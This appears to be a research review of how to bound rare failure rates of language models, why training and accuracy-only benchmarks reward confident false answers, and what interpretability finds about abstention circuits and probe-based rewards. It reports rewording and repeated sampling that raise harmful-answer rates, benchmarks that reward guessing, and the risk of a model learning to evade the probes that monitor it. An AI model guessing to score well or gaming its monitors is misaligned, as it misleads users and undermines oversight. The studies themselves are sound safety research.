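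Companies that already have many users can sample from something close to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI took past conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. OpenAI's post on the study reports that, in a test with GPT-5.4, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases where the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Knowing the direction helps a developer decide what to fix, but setting an operating limit requires the rate itself. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot repeat this with private conversations, although public collections of chats also gave informative estimates.

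The trials must also be independent. Test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that passes one variant will probably pass the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. By this approximation, 3,000 prompts in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. In the Claude 2 test, Anthropic drew five responses to each of the 328 prompts, and Kaur notes that the resulting 1,640 responses are not 1,640 independent trials.

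A test needs a human or automated judge to decide which answers are false. If the judge catches only 80% of false answers, a clean test of 3,000 questions supports a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%. This correction is small, but the tester can make it only if they know the judge's detection rate. False alarms are a bigger practical problem. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of correct answers will flag about 30 in a test of this size, and a person must clear each one before the test counts as clean. Using a second language model as the judge is also risky because models often made the same mistakes in the clinical comparison of 34 models.

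A limit applies only to the model that the tester examined. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update, which means drawing and checking a new sample. Butler and Finelli asked whether testers could avoid retesting by extrapolating from earlier repairs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach aviation levels of reliability, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

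Small changes in wording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. In one example, rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. Asking only once also understates the risk. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most probable answer to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

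Despite these results, a test can still bound the average failure rate if every trial uses a real user's wording and one answer sampled as in normal service, because the test then includes both kinds of variation in their natural proportions. The results do undermine a test whose questions all come from the same few writers, and any claim that a particular question is safe because the model answered it correctly once.

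### Long agent runs

Many models now work as agents, carrying out long sequences of steps without supervision. If each step fails independently with probability 1 in 1,000, a run of 200 steps contains at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely, so it is safer to count a whole run as one trial, which means that a test of 3,000 trials requires 3,000 complete runs.

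Testers sometimes save effort by starting an agent at prepared points along a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the meaning of such a test depends on what happens after a failed attempt. The paper considers dangerous tasks, where the agent's success is the outcome to avoid. Suppose the agent fails all ten tries at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, this record supports a claim that the agent has at most a 1 in 100 chance of completing the whole task. The claim covers 169 attempts at individual milestones if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

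An agent without saved progress must pass all four milestones in a row. If it passes each with a small probability *p*, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*⁴. With saved progress, it can retry each milestone separately, and the chance is roughly (*Bp*)⁴/24, which grows much faster with *B*. Both calculations assume that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared starting points, which the test doesn't check.

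### Searching for rare failures

Rare-event methods make failures more common during the test, then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues add a vector to a model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, and sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to produce as the original therefore counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

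The method also worked for hallucination in a test of two small models on 20 leading questions. The gain was smaller than for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) because hallucinations were more common and ordinary sampling already found them. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it gives an estimate, not an upper limit. If the altered model hardly ever produces a kind of failure that the original does, the estimate will probably be too low, and testers won't be able to tell from the sample.

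Other methods search over questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples more of them and reweights the results. For models with failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, the standard error was about 1% of the failure rate. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely prompts are to trigger extremely long answers. It needs only a model's replies, so it could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method keeps the prompts with the longest answers, searches near them for prompts with even longer ones, and repeats. The probabilities of the stages are multiplied, so three stages that each keep a tenth of the prompts reach events with a probability of 1 in 1,000. As few as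 200 queries were enough. But the probabilities refer to artificial prompts built from random numbers, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use. The method would also be hard to apply to many factual errors, because an answer such as a birthday is either right or wrong, which leaves no intermediate stages for the search to follow.

The July 2026 method of Nazeri and colleagues can prove a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer even when plain sampling finds none. In one test, they gave a small Llama model a request for dangerous information and a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Plain sampling produced no harmful answer, so the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability ran from 0 to 5.2%. Their search followed the branches of possible answers that looked most likely to turn harmful, and proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million.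 The true value could still lie anywhere between that bound and 5.2%, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000.

### What knowledge of the mechanism would add

More trials cannot extend a result to questions unlike those in the test. Knowing how a system works can justify that step. For example, engineers who understand a processor's circuits can infer from a successful test at one clock speed that it will also work at lower speeds.

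Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, measure how much such knowledge helps in testing conventional software. In their example, a safety monitor returns "safe" whenever its input is below 50, which is true of 99.43% of real inputs. A solver uses the program's code to prove in one step that every input below 50 takes this path. The tester then samples only from the remaining 0.57%, where each run is about 176 times as informative as a run on a random input. On programs whose failures are concentrated in rare inputs like these, their method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

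A language model gives the solver no readable rule of this kind. If researchers could identify one, they would need far fewer trials. Suppose a hospital wants a limit of 1 wrong answer in 100,000. Testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a wrong answer. Now suppose someone could prove that the model answers an identifiable 99% of the hospital's questions by copying from a correct table, and so cannot fail on them. The hospital could then allow up to 1 wrong answer in 1,000 on the other 1%, and 3,000 trials on those questions without a wrong answer would be enough.

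## Why training produces confident false answers

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues offered a statistical explanation of why language models state falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues refined it in a 2026 Nature paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that base models guess at facts that follow no pattern, and that common tests then reward the guessing.

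### From generating statements to judging them

A model that generates only valid statements must assign little or no probability to invalid ones. Anyone who can read its probabilities can therefore use them to judge whether a statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues reason in reverse that if the probabilities are a poor guide to validity, the model must also generate errors.

A finite set of plausible statements consists of valid ones, V, which include "I don't know", and errors, E. Training text follows a probability distribution p, which is assumed to contain no errors so that bad data can't be the cause of false answers. The model generates statements from its own distribution, p̂.

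Next, imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The judge accepts an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any model, however it works inside:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
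- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the judge gets wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones.
- δ is the calibration gap. Let T be the set of statements that the judge accepts. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the difference between how often the model generates statements in T and how often they occur in training text.

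This gap is between the model's output and its training text, whereas calibration in the usual sense compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

Each half of the test has weight ½, so 2 · err_iiv is the share of errors that the judge accepts plus the share of training text that it rejects.

Suppose the judge accepts *m* of the |E| errors, a share of *m*/|E|. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates one of them with probability at least *m*/|E|. These errors add at least as much to err as to 2 · err_iiv.

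Suppose also that the judge rejects a share *r* of training text. By the definition of δ, the model must generate rejected statements with total probability at least *r* − δ. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each rejected statement has probability at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least *r* − δ − |V|/|E|, must come from errors. Adding the two contributions gives the inequality.

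The inequality must hold even for models that never hallucinate. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check it for three such models in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai. A model that matches the training distribution perfectly makes no errors and has no calibration gap, and its judge is almost perfect. The same holds for a model that picks valid statements at random. A model that always answers "I don't know" has a large judging error, err_iiv, because its judge rejects every valid statement except that one. But it also writes "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text, so its calibration gap, δ, is large and cancels the large err_iiv.

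Ordinary training keeps δ small. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over statements x from the training text. If a model generates statements in T too often, slightly scaling down their probabilities lowers the loss at a rate of exactly δ. Training that can make such simple adjustments will therefore continue until δ is close to zero.

### Facts that follow no pattern

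The inequality matters most where no judge could reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A model can learn spelling rules from examples, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays "arbitrary facts" and model them by drawing each correct answer at random, independently of the others. If a person's birthday never appeared in training, a judge can do no better than chance. Its error rate is about ½, so the inequality implies that the model's own error rate on such people is close to 1.

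We can estimate how often a question will concern a person whose birthday the model has never seen, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is the share of mentions that are one-offs, here 20%. If we remove one mention at random, the chance that the remaining text doesn't include that person's birthday is exactly 20%. A new question from the same distribution is much like the removed mention, so about 20% of new questions will concern such people. A base model should get nearly all of these wrong.

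The errors are about people missing from the text, not the 200 who appear once. A model could memorise all 200 of those dates, which are used only to estimate how common the missing people are. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text covers 1,000 people, 200 of them once and 800 ten times each, it contains 8,200 mentions and its singleton rate is only 2.4%.

The formal result holds with a probability of at least 99%, where *N* is the number of training examples, sr is the singleton rate and |E| now means the smallest number of wrong answers to any question:

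err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 1,000 mentions, the square-root term is about 2.4, so there is no guaranteed minimum error rate and the 20% is only an expectation. With 100 million mentions and the same singleton rate, the term shrinks to about 0.015, and the guaranteed minimum is about 18% if δ is zero.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is nearly as high as it can be, by describing a learner whose error rate is close to the singleton rate. The learner memorises the date for each person whose date it has read, and for anyone else it picks one of the 365 dates uniformly at random.

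This learner also shows how a false answer can sound confident. For a birthday it has not memorised, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, so its uncertainty is clear from the probabilities. But its answer is a single sampled date, worded just like a memorised one. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, as one would expect from such guessing.

### The earlier theorem that calibrated models must hallucinate

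The singleton argument first appeared in a simpler form. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered a model that writes documents without any prompt, each containing at most one arbitrary fact. Their example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. A good predictor of text should give such sentences a fair probability because people write them, but nearly every one it invents will be false. With a probability of at least 99%, for *n* training documents:

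hallucination rate ≥ share of one-off facts − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The theorem requires the model's probabilities to match how often pieces of information occur in natural text. It also assumes regularity, meaning that unseen statements are equally likely to be true on average. *Innovation* (2026) shows that, without the regularity assumption, a version of the bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually rules nothing out. The 2025 theory adds prompts and "I don't know" answers, and extends the argument from arbitrary facts to every kind of error that a judge might make.

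Simulations by Miao and Kearns provide some experimental support for Kalai and Vempala's prediction. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), changing the share of novel facts in the training data changed the hallucination rate as predicted.

The theorem does not explain some well-known hallucinations, such as invented references to books and articles. These have caused much trouble, including a $5,000 fine for lawyers who cited non-existent cases. Most publications appear many times, on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for models to invent references, and suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. When the singleton rate is zero, the theorem gives no lower bound on errors, but the model can still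 make them.

### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training ought to remove many of these errors by teaching the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a probability *q* of being right, then:

expected score for guessing = q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0 = q

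expected score for abstaining = 0

Guessing has a higher expected score than declining whenever *q*, the chance that the guess is right, is above zero. A model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays can expect to score about 10 points and make about 3,640 false statements. If it declined every question, it would make no false statements but score zero.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

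A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows the effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's answers are unreliable. The researchers asked each question twice, once on its own and once with an instruction to guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
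|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, although its error rate was almost four times as high. Kalai and colleagues published a comparison in 2025 that showed the same pattern, with 24% correct and 75% wrong for o4-mini against 22% and 26% for a version of GPT-5-mini. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, so it had trailed because it abstained, not because it knew less. Guessing raised its share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9 points, or almost ten more wrong answers for each additional correct one. GPT-5-mini was also unreliable when it could abstain, since more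 than half of the answers it chose to give were wrong.

A second experiment tested whether accuracy scores discourage a known remedy. The model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut the error rate from about 28% to 9%, but accuracy also fell from 71% to 61%. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also made fewer errors but became less accurate. A developer who wants to lead an accuracy ranking would therefore leave the remedy out. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question.

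These results show what the tests reward, but not how strongly those rewards shape the models. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind. This is plausible, but they did not compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini is evidence that developers can resist the pressure to raise scores, since OpenAI released it even though it declined most of the questions and scored lower than its predecessor as a result.

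### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues accept that a model can escape the bound by abstaining, and they reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know". In a talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

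In the birthday example, suppose a model gives the right date for everyone it has read about and answers "I don't know" for the other 20%, while its training text always gives a date. The model writes "I don't know" 20 percentage points more often than the text does, so δ is 0.2, which cancels the 20% lower bound. To stop hallucinating, a model must therefore stop imitating its training text in this respect. The claim that models must hallucinate applies only to those that keep imitating it, as base models do.

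Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough to prevent confident false answers. The examples would record what the writers didn't know, which differs from what the model doesn't know, and a base model would learn to abstain about as often as the writers did. The learner described earlier has this flaw, since it abstains on unseen people at the same rate as the text and guesses the rest of the time.

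Another objection is that the theory classifies every answer as valid or wrong, but many questions have no fixed set of valid answers. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Whether that answer is wrong depends on what the user meant but didn't write. The theory also handles long answers poorly, because it counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, just like one that is invented throughout.

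Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, treats missing context directly. Let X be the prompt and Y the intended output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, measured in bits, and I(X; Y) is the part of it that the prompt removes. The "reliability ceiling" of a task is:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Suppose the right dose of a drug is one of eight equally likely values, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The prompt narrows it to two, but the choice between them depends on the patient's weight, which the user left out. The prompt has removed 2 of the 3 bits, so R* is ⅔. Majumdar proves that no model of any size can recover a larger share, because processing a prompt can't add information the prompt lacks. Supplying the weight would raise R* to 1.

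Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more context could remove and a permanent part that depends on taste or judgement. Factual questions and medical diagnosis have only the removable part, while creative writing has both. The objection is therefore weaker for the questions that matter most in high-stakes use, if the user or a search tool supplies the missing details. A ceiling below 1 also does not force a model to state falsehoods. In the dose example, a model that would be wrong half the time by guessing can avoid the error by asking for the weight.

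A third objection is that some errors have nothing to do with rare facts. Popular misconceptions appear often in training text, so a model may repeat them because it has learned the text well. The theory excludes these errors by assuming error-free text, and Kalai and colleagues reply that the mistakes in real text should only raise error rates. Post-training has reduced errors of this kind, including conspiracy theories. But the singleton rate is a poor guide to misconceptions, because widely repeated falsehoods have a low singleton rate.

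Faulty reasoning fits the theory better, because the inequality covers any task on which the model is bad at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. One example is an old type of language model that chose each word based only on the previous two. Such a model cannot determine whether "completely out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" that determines the answer comes earlier in the sentence than those two words. If both versions are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Modern models have a milder version of this problem with counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 receives DEEPSEEK as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of separate letters, which makes counting harder. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before answering, spells the word out and counts correctly.

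Denning argued that writing one token at a time causes errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that any distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, so word-by-word prediction alone creates no statistical need for errors. Majumdar shows how it can still make them worse. If each token has at least a probability ε of ruining the answer, the probability that an answer of *L* tokens stays acceptable is at most e^(−εL). For 1,000 tokens and an ε of 1 in 1,000, that limit is about 37%. The proof assumes that later text never repairs an earlier mistake, but models that check their own reasoning sometimes do repair one. The two results are compatible, since Kalai and colleagues give a minimum error rate for base models and Majumdar describes an additional source of error.

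The theory also assumes that users ask about topics in the same proportions as the training text covers them. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when this assumption fails, and a clinic for rare diseases would probably see them. A mismatch can also reduce errors, for example when users ask only about celebrities, whose birthdays are rarely missing from the training text.

### A known cause in unknown places

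The inequality holds whether or not anyone understands a model's weights. This suggests that, at least for arbitrary facts, opacity hides false answers but doesn't cause them. With a singleton rate of 20%, a model should get about 200 of 1,000 birthday questions wrong, but the rate doesn't show which ones. To judge a single answer, a hospital would have to know whether the training text contained the fact, whether the model retained it, and whether post-training taught the model to abstain when it hadn't. Majumdar's ceiling can't be used to judge a single answer either, because it describes a task and is the same for every model.

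For arbitrary facts, the training data can help predict which questions a model will get wrong. A developer could search the text for a person's birthday and flag the question if nothing turned up, without understanding the model's weights. Outsiders usually can't do this, because companies seldom release the text. The search would also miss errors such as an invented reference to a paper that the text mentions fifty times, or a wrong count of the letters in a word. Those errors depend on how the network used the information it had, so a developer has to look inside it to find them in advance.

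## What interpretability finds inside a model that answers wrongly

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations. They have found that a model's activations often carry a signal that it lacks the answer, but it answers anyway. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found such signals in open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict whether each of a model's answers was correct.

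Each probe's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On trivia questions, a probe for a Mistral model scored 0.85 when it read the activations at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The best measure based on the model's output probabilities scored 0.75. A probe that read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76.

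Orgad and colleagues also drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy, by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions. The groups that gained most included questions the model usually got wrong. For those questions, the network held information about the right answer that its normal way of choosing words did not use. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces such signals to information that flows from the question to the answer and to evidence in the generated answer itself.

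### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced one mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, declines to answer or fails to decline. Because single units in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, the researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made of 30 million "features" that often respond to one recognisable concept each. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced its answer. They then checked the result by turning features up or down in the original model.

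When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises that it has no record of such a person. The tracing suggests that declining is the default, because the chat format alone activates a group of "can't answer" features. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppress this group, and Haiku answers "Basketball". When the researchers artificially strengthened those known-name and known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. Haiku also guesses when it continues a plain sentence about Batkin outside the chat format, in one case writing "Pickleball". This fits the statistical account, in which a base model guesses and post-training can teach it to stop.

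The mechanism fails when Haiku recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-name features were weakly active and worked against the default. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, Haiku declined to answer. It also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, without any intervention.

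This helps to explain why models invent references, even though Kalai and Vempala found no statistical need for them to do so. In the Karpathy example, the model's familiarity with the author overrides the default, but that familiarity is a poor guide to whether the model can recall who wrote which paper.

The account is incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They also report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

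Similar features exist in other models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier sorted films, songs, cities and basketball players by whether a model could recall facts about them. In Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, they found some features that responded almost only to known names and others that responded almost only to unknown ones. One feature responded to the real film "12 Angry Men" and another to the invented "20 Angry Men". When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smallest Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed that feature's direction from the weights, the model declined far fewer than usual.

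Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the assistant. Post-training therefore seems to have reused an existing recognition mechanism. The features also affect recall directly, because the parts of the network that fetch facts about a name attend less to it when the unknown-name feature is high.

### When the subject is familiar

A test of familiarity should miss errors about subjects that appear often in the model's training data. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how badly such a test misses these errors. They had a Llama and a Mistral model complete 12,293 factual sentences, such as one that gives a person's birthplace. For each wrong completion, they blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's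 probabilities changed. A large change meant that the error rested on something the model had learned about the subject. For instance, a model may give Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago because the two names often occur together. If the change was small, the model was filling the gap without relevant knowledge.

| Llama: separating correct answers from | Best probe (AUROC) | Output probability (AUROC) |
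|---|---|---|
| errors without a learned association | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| errors built on a learned association | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the sorting method classes an error as associated only if it depends on the subject at least as strongly as the average correct answer does. But the two groups also looked alike in measurements the sorting did not use, such as the strength of the activations at the subject's name.

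A missing fact is often easier to detect than one the model has confused with a related fact, because the network responds differently to an unfamiliar subject. This partly reverses the expectation, from the start of the argument, that a network would have nothing to mark a fact it never learned. Confusions between related facts made up about 1% of the Llama model's errors on the least popular subjects but about 29% on the most popular ones, which users are also likely to ask about most.

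Training a model to decline has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained the Llama model to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to 1,000 others. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to such errors to only 33%.

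### Why the signal does not stop the answer

The studies so far locate signals but do not explain why a model that carries one still answers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examine the moment before the first token of the reply. The network gives every token a raw score, *z*, which the software then converts into a probability. The researchers listed tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "I don't know", and treated all others as the start of an answer. They define a margin for each prompt *x*:

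Δ(x) = (highest *z* among answering tokens) − (highest *z* among abstaining tokens)

A positive margin Δ means the model leans towards answering. Probabilities are proportional to exp(*z*), so exp(Δ) is the ratio of the leading answering token's probability to the leading abstaining token's. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no known answer, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

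Nguyen and colleagues computed the margin for ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ includes open questions that have no definite answer, SQuAD 2.0 includes passages that do not contain the answer, and MuSiQue includes questions that require several documents, one of which is missing. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 (0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset), but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

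The margin is a sum of contributions from the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP blocks, which process the information at each token. This let the researchers search for the components responsible, which they did in three stages. They gave each component a gate that can scale its output from 1 (fully on) down to 0 (off), and left the weights unchanged.

1. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
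2. Starting from that setting, they added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed closed are labelled abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the first setting, they added pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open are labelled commitment-promoting, which means that they favour answering.

Most gates followed the pressure. The rest form what Nguyen and colleagues call the commit-abstain circuit, which contains 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's components (median 5.2%). The push towards answering builds through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model ends up abstaining. When the model correctly abstains, the margin then drops sharply. When it wrongly answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the later correction is too small to make it negative.

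Further experiments support the claim that the correction is weak. When the researchers amplified the abstention-promoting components up to threefold, the models answered fewer unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but declined more answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Even when the researchers multiplied these components' outputs by 1,000, the models answered some unanswerable questions. Multiplying the commitment-promoting components' outputs by the same factor almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions.

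However, the labels simplify what the components do. Removing the commitment-promoting components should make models abstain more, but switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) far outnumbered switches the other way (3.4%). Removing them also reduced the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing the same number of random components. These components therefore help distinguish the two kinds of question as well as drive the model to answer.

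Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to answer, using each circuit component's contribution separately instead of the total. On held-out questions it made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin did. A similar network that used randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached only about 69%, no better than the margin. But HaMI, an earlier probe that uses the full activations without locating any circuit, reached about 79%, so most of the gain is possible without identifying the mechanism.

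The improvement also came mainly from fewer needless refusals, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. If half the test questions were unanswerable, as the other published rates imply, the new policy still answered about 25% of those, down from about 30%. A hospital would care more about these answers than about needless refusals. The study covers false answers only to questions that nobody could answer from the information available. A wrong birthday or a wrong dose is a false answer to an answerable question, which the circuit was not designed to explain.

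### Probes as training rewards

If a model's activations carry a signal that the model doesn't act on, developers could train it to act on that signal. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They used reinforcement learning, which shifts a model towards responses that earn a higher reward. The reward is usually hard to compute because someone or something has to look up every claim.

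Their system uses two probes to find errors. One marks the factual claims in a long answer, and the other estimates whether each claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes then grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores form part of the reward. The researchers trained all four probes on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search. They estimate that using Gemini directly for the first 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000, while the probes cost about $3,800.

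Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary, specifies the test set as 999 prompts held back from a collection of about 20,000, which ask for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Compared with the original Gemma model, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. That figure has three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own.
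- 35 points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which led to fewer false claims later in the same answer.
- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections resolving the flagged claims themselves.

Most of the benefit therefore requires the probes to keep running while people use the model. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the untrained model already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so the reward training accounts for a little under half of the total. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so its lower count did not come from saying less. Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a false claim that Gemini accepts could go undetected in both steps. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

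Training against a probe can ruin it, because the model may learn to produce activations that score well without becoming more accurate. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that the model in training could raise its reward only by changing its text. After training, the reward probes were as good at choosing among 32 candidate corrections using the trained model's activations as using the original's. The detection probes, which were not part of the reward, also still worked on the trained model. Of the claims they flagged, 85% were false, but they caught only 56% of all false claims. Prasad and colleagues add that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

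### What an explanation would have to deliver

These detection rates are too low for most high-stakes limits. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 claims are false. A probe with the rates above would flag 66 claims, 56 of them false, and leave 44 false claims among the other 934. The share of false claims would fall from 10% overall to 4.7% of the unflagged claims. To reach 1 in 1,000, the probe would have to catch about 99% of false claims.

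Probes also often do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. A probe rarely beat the model's own output probabilities on a new task unless the task required similar skills. Nguyen and colleagues' policy transferred better, but its gain fell to 6.9 points on two new sets of questions. A hospital could still test a model and its probe together and set a limit for the answers that pass the probe. The probe might lower that limit, but the limit still would not cover untested kinds of question.

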